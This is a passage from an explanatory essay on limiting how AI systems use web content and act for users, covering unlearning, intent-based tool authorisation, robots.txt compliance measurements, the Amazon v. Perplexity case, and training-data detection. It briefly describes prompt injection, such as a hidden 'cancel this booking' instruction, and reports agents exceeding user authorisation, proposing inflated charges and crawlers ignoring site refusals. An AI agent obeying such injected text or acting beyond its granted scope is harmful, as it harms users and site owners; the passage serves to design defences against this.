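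If the model counts as something created by exercising a right, Park and Sandhu's rule applies the 24-hour limit to it, and the company has to delete the whole model on Tuesday morning because of one article. If it doesn't count, the company can put the story's content outside the policy's control by training on it. ODRL lets the newspaper attach a remedy to its prohibition, as in a W3C example where a company that wrongly indexes some data has to anonymise it. For training, the obvious remedy would be to remove the story's influence from the model.

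Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of specific data from a trained model. The reliable method is to train the model again without that data, but for a large model this costs about as much as the original training. Developers can reduce the cost by training separate parts of the model on separate portions of the data, then retraining only the affected part. However, they have to plan for this from the start, and the divided model may perform worse.

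Approximate methods adjust the finished model so that it no longer produces the unwanted text. They take much less computation and can stop a model from reproducing a passage. However, some of the material apparently stays in the model, because by 2025 researchers had recovered it by briefly training such models on related text, and in some cases just by storing the parameters at lower precision.

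Unlearning a single news story is also hard to verify, because dozens of other outlets probably reported the same ruling. The model could still explain the ruling after perfect unlearning, so the newspaper couldn't tell from the answers whether the company had done anything. A company can realistically offer to leave the story out of its next model, which is also how Google phrased its promise about the shared training token. For the current model, the decision about using the story has to be made before training begins. After that, the newspaper can ask for compensation but can't withdraw the article.

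### Copies, accounts and actions

Grounding suits the formalism much better. The company reads its stored copy again for each answer, so a system can check or refuse each use. If the permission ends on Tuesday, the chatbot can stop consulting the story then without any change to the model. The policy still needs a rule for saved answers, and the company has to run the checks honestly, but both sides can at least write down what compliance would involve.

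How well an employer or other data owner can control what a user's agent does with data depends largely on where the data is. If an employer lets an assistant search the company mailbox for one invoice, the mail server stays under the employer's control. The server can examine each request, detect when the assistant starts reading the payroll folder, and cut off access when the task is done. This requires no trusted hardware on anyone else's premises.

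The server can't control what the assistant does with messages it has already read. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that filtering an agent's final answer isn't enough, because sensitive data can leak at earlier steps. They also warn that agents often hold broader permissions than a task requires. They recommend information flow control for developers who can add only one advanced safeguard. It is the only mechanism in their comparison that covers both leaks from combining harmless pieces of data and inferences drawn across several sessions.

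Like a training step, some of the assistant's actions can't be undone. If the assistant forwards the invoice to the wrong person, the employer can't recall the message by closing the mailbox, even a second later, so any check on the recipient has to happen before the server sends it.

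## Agents acting for a user: the user's task and the site's terms

The employer's mail server can check an invoice's recipient only if it has a record of which recipient the employee meant. Most servers don't have one. They can identify the assistant making the request and the general permissions someone approved when setting it up.

A standing permission like this has to cover every task the assistant may ever receive. Suppose an airline issues a traveller's assistant a token, a digital pass that it presents with each request. The token lets it read, change and cancel her bookings and download her travel history, all of which she may want over a year. But when she only asks which terminal her flight leaves from, the assistant can still cancel the flight. An identity check can't distinguish this request from a request to cancel, because the assistant and its token are the same in both cases.

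This risk is fairly small with ordinary software, because a programmer has decided which calls it makes. A language model, however, chooses its own steps, and anything it reads can influence the choice. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction such as "cancel this booking" in a web page or email that the agent will read. If the agent follows the instruction, the airline receives a valid request from an authorised assistant.

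An agent can also exceed what the user authorized when no attacker is involved. Users usually state a goal and let the agent choose how to reach it. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that two ways of reaching the same goal may use different data and services, and that permission for one need not cover the other. For example, an assistant writing a report from confidential records could process them on the user's computer or disclose them to another company by sending them to a hosted service.

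The traveller could limit the assistant to what she has just asked for, if someone could turn her request into rules. The airline may have its own limits, and may not want AI agents on its site at all.

### From a request to a permission

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose deriving permission from the request. They add three steps to a gateway, a server that every action of the agent has to pass through. The gateway already holds a fixed policy for each assistant and can turn risky actions into drafts for a person to approve.

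First, the gateway turns the user's message into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what she asked for. The certificate lists the allowed types of action, such as reading, updating or exporting, along with the records they may apply to and the largest permitted effect. It also includes an expiry time and a confidence score for the gateway's interpretation of the message. The gateway bases the certificate only on the user's own authenticated message. Web pages, attachments and the agent's memory may help the agent plan, but they can't add anything to the certificate.

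The gateway then removes every tool that the certificate doesn't cover from the list the model sees. Finally, it checks each call the model proposes, including the details, since a permitted tool can still do too much. In simplified notation:

```
visible tools  =  tools allowed by the fixed policy
                  ∩ tools allowed by the certificate

eligible(call) =  the fixed policy allows the call
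                  and the certificate is valid
                  and the call's type, target and effect
                      are within the certificate
```

The gateway rejects an ineligible call or prompts the user to clarify. It may carry out an eligible call immediately, or first require a draft, a confirmation, or a preflight, which calculates the call's effects without causing them.

Because a call has to meet all three conditions, even a badly wrong certificate can't give the agent more than the fixed policy does. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model. Keeping the agent within the user's request is harder, because the certificate has to match the request and the gateway has to estimate each call's effect correctly.

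The certificate resembles the purpose labels in earlier databases, but its purpose comes from the user's words instead of the program requesting access. Zhu and Wang do not claim to know what the user privately intends.

### Rebooking a flight

Suppose the traveller writes, "Move my flight to Lisbon on Monday 14 December to Tuesday morning, for no more than €80 extra." The fixed policy allows her assistant to search for flights, to read, change and cancel bookings, and to export her travel history.

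Zhu and Wang would split this task into two certificates, so that the assistant can't change anything before she has seen the options. The first lets it read the booking and search for flights on Tuesday morning. It finds one at 08:10 for an extra €45 and another at 11:30 for €70. She chooses the earlier flight, and the gateway issues the second certificate:

```
allowed action:   update
denied actions:   cancel, create, export
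booking:          K7Q2
new flight:       Tuesday 15 December, 08:10
maximum charge:   €45
review:           draft, then confirmation
expires:          in 5 minutes
```

The gateway would treat these calls differently:

| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move K7Q2 to the 08:10 flight for €45 | Permitted, as a draft that she confirms | Matches the certificate |
| Move K7Q2 to the 08:10 flight in business class for €310 | Refused | Right tool, but the charge is too high |
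| Move her husband's booking as well | Refused | Wrong booking |
| Cancel K7Q2 and buy a new ticket for €25 less | Refused | Cancelling and creating bookings aren't allowed |

The last call might be in her interest, and it could well pass the planning test of Tschantz and colleagues, which checks whether an action belongs to the best plan for a purpose. The gateway refuses it because she asked for a change and may have reasons to keep the booking, such as a refund condition the assistant hasn't read. The assistant can still suggest the cheaper option and let her decide.

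### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang first tested the rules with scripts instead of language models. In a small test with seven attack or ambiguous tasks, the agent took an unsafe action in all seven when it was only instructed to behave. Hiding tools reduced this to two, and checking each call reduced it to zero. Hiding tools did not stop an attacker from using a permitted tool with a larger amount.

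A larger scripted test had 176 tasks, 74 of them attacks or ambiguous requests. With only the fixed policy, the gateway always left a risky tool visible or accepted an action that didn't fit the request. With certificates the researchers wrote themselves, it never did. This is good evidence that the gateway follows its rules, but not that anyone can produce correct certificates from real requests.

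Language models often got that part wrong. Three models with downloadable weights, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B, each turned 55 requests into certificates. They identified the type of action correctly 73% to 85% of the time, but the exact records only 18% to 58% of the time. In the flight example, a model might correctly identify that the traveller wants to change a booking but not identify the right booking.

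The main test ran the whole process, with the same models writing the certificates and proposing the actions. There were 34 invented tasks, and each model attempted each task three times:

| Type of task | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or ambiguous | 198 | No unsafe action carried out, but 40 unsafe drafts accepted |
| Ordinary | 108 | None completed directly; 36 drafts produced for approval |

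In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the agent proposed a larger amount than the user had asked for, and the certificate wasn't precise enough to catch it. The other 16 came from tools whose descriptions presented a deletion as the creation of a record. A person could still have rejected all of these drafts, but someone who approves dozens a day may not notice that €45 has become €450. An attacker could also flood reviewers with plausible drafts until they stop reading carefully.

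In the ordinary tasks, some of the 36 drafts may have been what the user needed, since a person should approve certain changes. But in 67 of the other trials, the agent made a malformed call, such as one with a record identifier in the wrong format. The system was also slow, with the slowest 5% of runs taking at least 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model.

Zhu and Wang then calculated how stricter checks on amounts and records would have changed the results of the same trials. The checks would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts, but also 21 of the 36 useful ones. Zhu and Wang wrote these checks after looking at the failures, so the checks would probably do less well on new attacks.

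The result of zero unsafe actions also calls for some caution, because the certificates may have added little to it. Zhu and Wang didn't run the models with the fixed policy alone, and in the scripted test of 176 tasks, that policy had already prevented every unsafe action by turning it into a draft. The certificates clearly reduced the number of tools the agent could see, removing about 80% of them in the trials with models.

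All three models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably copy an amount or a booking number more reliably. Better models would make the certificates more useful, but people would still write ambiguous requests.

### Policies, tokens and signed mandates

Conseca, which Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian presented in 2025, also creates a new policy for each task. A language model writes rules about which tools the agent may use and what values it may pass to them, and ordinary code enforces those rules. According to Zhou and Zhang, Conseca derives these policies from context designated as trusted. For the traveller, trusted context might include her list of bookings but not the text of an airline's web page.

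Conseca's policies can be more specific than Zhu and Wang's action types, because the model can write a rule for each tool. But a model that misreads the task will write the wrong rules, whereas Zhu and Wang's fixed policy would at least limit the damage. Other systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey start from the agent's plan and choose permissions to cover it, which helps when the request doesn't mention the steps.

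These methods restrict the agent from the user's side. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act on someone's account at another company, can bring the site in as well. An ordinary OAuth permission is a short label such as `bookings.write`, which would cover every booking. Rich authorisation requests, which the IETF standardised in 2023 as RFC 9396, allow much more detail:

```
"authorization_details": [{
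  "type": "flight_change",
  "actions": ["change"],
  "identifier": "K7Q2",
  "newFlight": "2026-12-15T08:10",
  "maxCharge": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "45.00" }
}]
```

The airline would define the type `flight_change` and its fields. It would show the traveller the proposed change, and if she agreed, it would issue a token for that change alone. Its servers could then refuse any other use of the token. However, the assistant's software would still write the request she approves. If an injected instruction had changed the flight in that request, she would have to notice the error on the consent screen.

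Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has two main kinds of payment mandate, both signed by the user. A cart mandate covers a particular purchase at a particular price. An intent mandate sets conditions in advance so that the agent can buy when the user isn't there, for example if a seat on Tuesday morning costs less than €80 before Friday. The seller and the payment companies can check the signature, and it may later serve as evidence if the user disputes the charge.

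| Method | Source of the limit | Who checks it | Whether the airline can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent certificate | The gateway's reading of the user's message | The gateway | Only if it runs the gateway |
| Conseca | A policy that a model writes for the task | Code that runs with the agent | Usually not |
| Rich authorisation request | A structured request that the user approves | The airline | Yes |
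| Payment mandate | Terms that the user signs | The seller and payment companies | Yes, for the purchase |

The last two methods specify what the agent may do, but rarely why. For a single well-defined action, specifying the action can largely replace stating the purpose. An airline that receives an authorisation to change K7Q2 doesn't need to know that the traveller has a meeting. But someone can use the same page for an answer, a database or a training set, and a newspaper couldn't tell from any of these four methods how its pages will be used.

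### Unclear requests and later uses

If the traveller had written "Sort out my Lisbon trip, I can't do Monday", she might have meant a later flight, an earlier one or a cancellation. Zhu and Wang's gateway should assign low confidence to every reading and ask her which she meant. People use an assistant to avoid such questions, but a gateway that guesses may give the agent permission for something she never wanted.

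It is worse if the model is confident but wrong. For example, the traveller may have two bookings to Lisbon, and the model may put the wrong one in the certificate. Every later check then passes, because the gateway compares the agent's calls with the certificate and not with what she meant. She may not notice the mistake if the consent screen shows only "K7Q2". Showing the route, the date and the passengers' names would help, and would take the developer very little work.

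Circumstances can also change after she gives permission. Zhou and Zhang describe a case where the recipient's contact details change, or the sender withdraws approval, after an assistant has prepared a message but before it sends it. In the flight example, the airline might raise the charge between her confirmation and the change. If the assistant gets no reply and tries again, it might pay twice. A short expiry time helps with old permissions, but the gateway also has to check the price and the booking's status just before it acts.

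None of this controls what happens to data after the assistant reads it. To change the flight, the assistant may have to read the traveller's passport number and her companion's name. Zhu and Wang say that their certificate doesn't prove that every later use of returned data respects a privacy purpose. The certificate can expire after five minutes while the passport number stays in the assistant's memory. Lahjouji and Colaco note that data an agent stores in one session can reach a different user in another. The gateway could reduce the risk by returning only the fields a task needs.

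### Whether an agent is like a browser

Even a perfect certificate would show only what the traveller has permitted. She can allow her assistant to open a web page, but the site may disallow it in robots.txt.

AI companies often argue that robots.txt doesn't apply to agents acting for a user. Web standards call a browser a "user agent" because it fetches pages for a person, and nobody expects Chrome or Safari to check robots.txt before opening one. Crawlers, however, follow links without a person requesting each page. The companies argue that if a reader could open an article herself, she can send a program to open it and explain it to her. People already use screen readers, translation tools and ad blockers without asking each site first.

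Site operators reply that an assistant doesn't behave much like a browser. To answer one question, it may open dozens of pages in a few seconds, and the site pays to serve them all. It usually doesn't look at the ads that fund free articles. The company behind it may also keep a copy of what it reads and later use that copy for other readers or for training.

The advertising complaint is real, but it also applies to readers who use ad blockers. The burden on a site depends on the number of requests, which the site could reasonably limit for people, crawlers and assistants alike. The third complaint is harder to answer by comparing assistants to browsers. An ordinary browser doesn't need to send each page to its maker, but an assistant often has to send at least part of the page to its operator's servers, because the model runs there.

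### What the operators tell sites

Most large operators have adopted the browser argument in their documentation, including Google and OpenAI, whose user-triggered fetchers may ignore robots.txt. In 2025, Perplexity similarly wrote that Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt because a user requested the page, and Meta wrote that its fetcher for user-supplied links may bypass the file.

Anthropic's documentation from the same period, by contrast, listed Claude-User, which fetches pages for people who ask Claude a question, among the agents that a site can refuse through robots.txt. A newspaper that adds the same two-line rule to its robots.txt file for each company's assistant would therefore block some of its readers' assistants and not others, depending on whether each operator considers its assistant a kind of browser.

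These policies also give operators a reason to describe a fetch as user-triggered, since they then don't have to follow the file. A site that disagrees can still block the agent at its server if it can recognise the agent. Whether a site can do so was central to a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser called Comet.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet is a browser that runs on the user's computer, like Chrome, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to find something on Amazon and buy it using her account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for the next step.

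Before Perplexity released Comet in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products weren't allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity chose not to send a User-Agent string showing that Comet's Assistant was active. Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

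Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It had a strong precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a company that let people manage several social networks in one place. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, that ruling allowed a platform to withdraw a third party's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords.

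In March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts during the case. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", though she had indicated it was a close call. Perplexity appealed, and a series of stays kept the injunction from taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

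The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August 2026. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the court that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as her tool. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or company, not software. Perplexity could still have been liable if it had used the Assistant to enter Amazon's servers itself, but receiving screenshots and sending back instructions wasn't enough.

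The court relied on a description of the system in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, which McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) wrote for the digital rights group, Mozilla and several other organisations. According to the brief, only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon's server, and Perplexity's servers never access it directly. Perplexity had compared this to Safari filling in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't choose products, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

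Smith didn't fully adopt either comparison. He distinguished the Power Ventures case because the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and had mostly discussed whether the access was authorised. He also worried about users, because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, a customer who had asked the Assistant to buy something might be guilty of helping.

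Amazon argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option and so damage customers' opinion of the store. The court found the evidence for this weak, partly because those customers had chosen to use the Assistant. Amazon's evidence about security risks didn't persuade the court either.

Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

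The August opinion had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. On 21 September, Amazon changed its approach and filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If that statement was about how the Assistant reaches Amazon, the accusation could reopen the question of access, because the Ninth Circuit explicitly limited its ruling to the facts it had.

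At about the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violates terms "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

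The ruling therefore supports operators less than the browser argument suggests. It concerns one preliminary injunction under two anti-hacking laws and doesn't discuss whether anyone has to follow robots.txt. It also depends on Comet running on the user's computer. Google-Agent runs on Google's servers, which contact the site themselves, so a court could find that Google is the one accessing the site, even at a user's request.

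### "Acting for a user" as a category of use

Amazon's terms don't distinguish between tasks. The company objects to an unauthorised agent whether it is comparing prices or placing an order, and the court didn't ask Amazon to judge the task either. Permissions based on use could be more precise. For example, a site might allow agents acting for a user to read public pages and fill in forms, and refuse all other automated visits.

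A site receives only the request. If an operator labels a fetch as user-triggered, the site's owner can't tell whether a person asked for the page or the operator is mislabeling a fetch meant for an index. Authenticating the agent would prove which company sent the request, but would give no information about any user behind it.

Rich authorisation requests and payment mandates can supply this proof when the user has an account or pays, so the airline can check that this traveller approved this change. But most visits to the newspaper involve neither. If every assistant had to present its user's signature before opening an article, readers could no longer read anonymously, and the newspaper would collect personal data it doesn't otherwise need. A signature from the operator alone would avoid both problems, but the newspaper would again have to trust the operator's word.

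Even an honest operator would have trouble deciding which fetches count as made for a user. A traveller may ask once for a daily check of fares and then forget, so the agent visits the airline's site every morning for a year. An assistant may open forty pages to answer one question, or load pages in advance because it expects a follow-up. It may also keep an article and use it again when another reader asks about the same ruling. Each of these fetches began with a person's request, but reusing a stored article for other readers looks more like what a search index does than what a browser does.

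An operator could make the category more useful by promising limits on what its agent takes and what happens to that content, as well as on what prompts the visit. It might promise to fetch only what the task needs, show the result only to the person who asked, and delete its copy when the task is done. The newspaper could detect some violations, such as an agent taking far more pages than one question would require. It would have to trust the operator on the rest, as it does with a promise not to train on its content.

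These limits would also deal better with the man who wants two hundred articles for his firm's training set. A rule that admits any agent acting for a user would admit his, because he did ask it to fetch the articles. If the rule also limits the number of pages and forbids training, the operator has grounds to refuse the agent at the third or fourth article, even if the man never says they are for training.

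## Finding out whether a stated limit was respected

An AI company can violate a newspaper's stated limits in two ways. Its crawler may fetch a page that robots.txt disallows, and the newspaper's server will log the request. Or the company may fetch an article with permission to use it for search and later train a chatbot on the copy, which adds nothing to the log.

Researchers know much more about forbidden fetching than about forbidden use, because anyone who runs a website can measure it.

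### Fetching against instructions

The most careful measurement is *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study of 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites between 12 February and 29 March 2025. The researchers also ran an experiment on one busy site, changing its robots.txt file every two weeks. The first version disallowed only three areas of the site, the second set a 30-second delay between requests, the third allowed most crawlers only one directory, and the last disallowed the whole site. For each crawler, the researchers calculated the share of requests that obeyed the file, always counting requests for robots.txt itself as obeying.

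| Crawler | Did the operator promise to obey? | One directory open | Whole site disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0% | 3% |

Under the full ban, GPTBot and ClaudeBot requested nothing except robots.txt. This suggests that a newspaper can keep these two training crawlers out, at least if it closes the whole site to them. Apple had made the same promise, but Applebot's behaviour hardly changed when the rules did. Across all the crawlers, 62% of requests respected the waiting time and only 26% respected the full ban. The 62% somewhat overstates the effect of the waiting rule, since many crawlers were already that slow before the rule required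 it.

A smaller 2024 test by Liu and colleagues had a more encouraging result. According to Kim and colleagues, seven AI crawlers visited the test site. Six obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The seventh, Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise, ignored the file.

In each of the two stricter Duke tests, 15 of 47 crawlers never requested robots.txt. On other university sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently rechecked the file within a week, so a newspaper that adds a refusal today can't assume that every crawler will have read it a week from now.

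Impostors probably explain little of the disobedience. Almost all of GPTBot's requests came from one network, and the researchers treated the few from elsewhere as suspicious. They found possible impostors for 18 crawlers, mostly with fewer than five requests each, although the university's filters may have blocked others. Programs that don't give a crawler's name are a bigger problem. Headless browsers, which load pages without showing them on a screen, obeyed the full ban in about 1% of their requests.

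More recent figures come from TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge AI companies for access and so benefits when robots.txt looks weak. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter, the share was 30% overall and 42% for ChatGPT-User, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. OpenAI did not remove its wording about robots.txt and ChatGPT-User until 9 December, so for most of that quarter sites had reason to expect the crawler to obey.

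According to PPC Land (2026), TollBit reported that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers in Europe had reached disallowed pages in the first half of 2026. The new figure covers only European agents that fetch a page when a user asks a question, so it doesn't mean that compliance improved. TollBit also counts every request to a disallowed page, including those by agents whose operators openly say they ignore the file. Such a request goes against the newspaper's instruction but doesn't break any promise by the operator.

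A low count of violations can also mislead, because it may only mean that few sites have set a limit. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. All these measurements also miss crawlers that pass for human visitors. TollBit's chief executive has a product to sell, but he made a fair point when he told Digiday that AI companies can switch between dozens of scraping tools.

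### Who decides what a crawl is for

Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers and charging them, publishes the best-known breakdown of AI crawling by purpose. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives these shares of requests from July to September 2026:

| Purpose | Share |
|---|---|
| Training | 47.6% |
| Mixed | 38.9% |
| Search | 8.3% |
| A user's request | 3.7% |
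| Undeclared | 1.6% |

*A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025) explains that Cloudflare takes these declared purposes from the operators or other industry sources, and uses "undeclared" when neither gives one. Cloudflare doesn't track what happens to a page after a crawler collects it. If OpenAI trained on pages that OAI-SearchBot had collected, Cloudflare would still list those requests under search.

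The labels also change after the fact. In the summer of 2025, Cloudflare attributed nearly 80% of AI crawling to training, but it had no category for mixed crawlers then. Its current data put training at about 41% for the same quarter. TechnologyChecker first published a search share of 16.45% for August 2026. When it retrieved the data for that month again on 1 October, the share was 8.35% because Cloudflare had moved some crawlers from search to training.

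Other companies count differently. Fortune (2026) reported that HUMAN Security, a cybersecurity firm, put training crawlers at 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. So these statistics show only roughly what operators say they are doing, and the newspaper can't use them to check whether any operator told the truth.

### Testing a model for one article

To find out about training from outside, the newspaper has to examine the model. Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method gives the model an article and measures how well it predicts each successive word:

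```
loss = − (1/n) × Σ log p(word i | all earlier words)
```

Here n is the number of words and p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. (Real models work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that the model was trained on the article. But the loss is also low for a routine weather report, which is easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on it. Better methods try to correct for this, for example by comparing the loss with that of a second model.

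Tests for whether a text was used to train a model still don't work very well. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on the OLMo 2 language models, covers texts from every stage of training. Its comparison texts resemble the training texts in three important respects, which matters because a careless test may only detect that one group is newer than the other. The best method reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning that a randomly chosen training text had a 68% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen comparison text. Guessing would give 50%. Curated mathematics was much easier to detect than anything else, but that doesn't help a newspaper find out whether its articles were used.

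Suppose the scores of the two groups form bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.68, a test strict enough to flag only 1% of the texts the model never trained on will catch about 5% of those it did. The newspaper runs this test on 10,000 articles:

| Articles the company trained on | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged article was in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0% |
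| 1,000 | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 50 | 83% |

A flag multiplies the odds that an article was used in training by about five, but the final odds still depend mostly on the starting odds, which the two sides dispute. Even if the company is innocent, the test will flag a hundred of the newspaper's 10,000 articles. The newspaper could take the most striking one to court, and the company would be right to ask about the other 9,999. Loosening the test to catch 27% of the training texts would raise the rate of false flags to 10%.

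Many companies also don't let outsiders see the probabilities that these tests need. The newspaper can instead turn off web search and ask the chatbot to continue an article from its opening lines. If the chatbot produces several paragraphs word for word, this is much stronger evidence that it was trained on the article than a low loss is. But models do this for few articles, usually those that appeared many times in the training data, so a failure to recite an article doesn't show that it was left out.

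### Testing many articles, or planting a marker

Weak evidence about single articles can add up. Dataset inference compares the average score of many suspect texts with the average of similar texts that the model can't have seen. With the same bell curves, the two averages lie about 0.66 standard deviations apart. With 200 articles in each group, the standard error of that difference is 0.1, so the difference is more than six times as large and almost certainly not due to chance. If the company had trained on only one in ten of the suspect articles, the expected difference would shrink to 0.066, too small to distinguish from chance. The newspaper would then need thousands of articles in each group to detect it.

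The newspaper also needs a fair comparison group, which may be hard to find because everything it has published could be in the training data. Articles written after the model's training cover different news, and unpublished drafts may not have been edited. With thousands of articles, even a small difference of this kind can look like proof that the model was trained on the newspaper's work.

A publisher can avoid this problem by preparing the test before it publishes. For example, the newspaper's software could write 1,000 odd but harmless sentences, publish one at random in an article and keep the other 999 secret. The newspaper can later check whether a model predicts the published sentence better than all the others. If the model was never exposed to that sentence, the chance of this is one in 1,000. The random choice makes the comparison fair, so nobody has to find comparable articles.

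*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) develops such markers into a formal method, called SIGIL, intended for use as evidence in court. Human readers mustn't notice the marker, and the test must have a controlled rate of false positives. These aims conflict somewhat with the need for the model to memorize the marker. A strange sentence repeated a hundred times is easier to memorize, but developers often remove duplicates and obvious junk before training.

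Researchers can test detection methods on models they train themselves. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added 4,000 short dialogues to the training data once each, and another 4,000 with a rare token at the end. Some methods were clearly better than others at detecting these texts. Controlling the false positive rate protects the company from a wrong accusation, but it doesn't ensure that the newspaper will detect a real breach.

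Even a convincing result shows only that the text was in the training data. The company may have found the article on a site that republished it, or trained the model before the newspaper refused. Markers could help show how the text got there, because the newspaper can give different visitors different ones. If it serves one sentence only to OAI-SearchBot and an OpenAI model later recognises that sentence, a copy collected for search was probably used for training. The newspaper would have to keep the differences very small, since search engines penalise sites that show their crawlers different text from what readers see.

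### What citations and fetch times can establish

Grounding is easier to investigate because a chatbot that consults the newspaper's court story while answering may link to it, and the fetch may appear in the newspaper's log seconds before the answer.

Someone at the newspaper can test this deliberately. She puts a new page online with an invented detail in it, such as the name of a fictional bakery, waits for the site's crawlers to visit, and asks the chatbot about it:

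| What she sees | What she can conclude |
|---|---|
| A fetch by the company's agent, then an answer with the bakery's name | The company almost certainly used the page for grounding |
| The name, but no fetch at that time | The answer came from a stored copy or from another company's index |
| An old version of a page she has since corrected | The stored copy is out of date, or the model learned the old text in training |
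| A fetch, but no sign of the page in the answer | The company has the page, and may or may not have used it |

A correction made an hour ago is especially useful, because a model that finished training months earlier can't have learned it. If the newspaper has refused grounding but the answer includes the correction, the company appears to have ignored the refusal, unless a user pasted in the text.

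A citation alone is weaker evidence. A chatbot can attach a link to a sentence it could have written without the article, and it can use an article without linking to it. A citation also doesn't prove the company visited the site. PPC Land reports an analysis in which sites that blocked AI crawlers still appeared in AI citations. The chatbot may have got their content through a search index, a partner's copy or other pages that quote them.

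These tests also don't show how long the company keeps the page. An answer that repeats last week's wording shows that somebody still has a copy. If the wording disappears, the company may have deleted its copy or stopped using it.

### Evidence from inside the company

An auditor who can search the training data doesn't need to guess from the model's behaviour whether a text was used. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so anyone can look for an article in it. *OLMo-Detect* used this access to confirm that its comparison texts weren't in the data. Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, but in its copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times was able to search some of OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided.

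Finding the article doesn't show whether the company ignored a refusal. To determine that, an auditor needs company records of where each copy came from, when the crawler fetched it, what preference applied that day, and which training runs used it. If the company uses one crawl for both search and training, the auditor also needs to see how it separated the copies. A company that starts keeping these records after a complaint can't reconstruct them for models it has already trained.

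The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the template for this summary, large developers list the top tenth of the web domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content. A national newspaper might find its domain on the list, but a village paper probably won't, even if the developer used its articles. The summary doesn't list individual pages or the preferences attached to them. It is most useful for prompting further questions, which a regulator may have the power to pursue.

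Audits also have a gap, because an auditor sees the data that the developer chooses to present. A developer could narrow this gap by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its training set before training starts. If anyone altered the set afterwards, the fingerprint would no longer match. But the developer could still train on a second set that it never mentioned. Researchers have proposed repeating short stretches of the training to check that the declared data produce the recorded changes in the model, but this takes expensive hardware and full access to the developer's systems. An ordinary audit would more likely check a sample of documents and interview some engineers, which would catch honest mistakes more readily than fraud.

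### Why a rule about use still needs a name

The newspaper can't use this evidence to hold anyone to a declaration unless it knows who made it. Suppose an unidentified crawler declares "search only" and takes the whole archive. A year later, the newspaper finds one of its markers in a chatbot. It can prove that the chatbot's developer trained on the text, but not that this developer made the declaration. Purpose-based permission therefore still requires an identifiable party to answer for each declaration, even though the newspaper may not care who visits as long as they respect the limits.

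Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, make roughly this argument for Cloudflare, calling for crawlers to identify themselves verifiably and declare what they intend to do. One method for the first part is Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group took up in 2025. It relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at an address on its own domain. With each request, its crawler sends something like this, in simplified form:

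```
Signature-Agent:   where to find ExampleBot's public key
Signature-Input:   signed parts = the site's name, Signature-Agent
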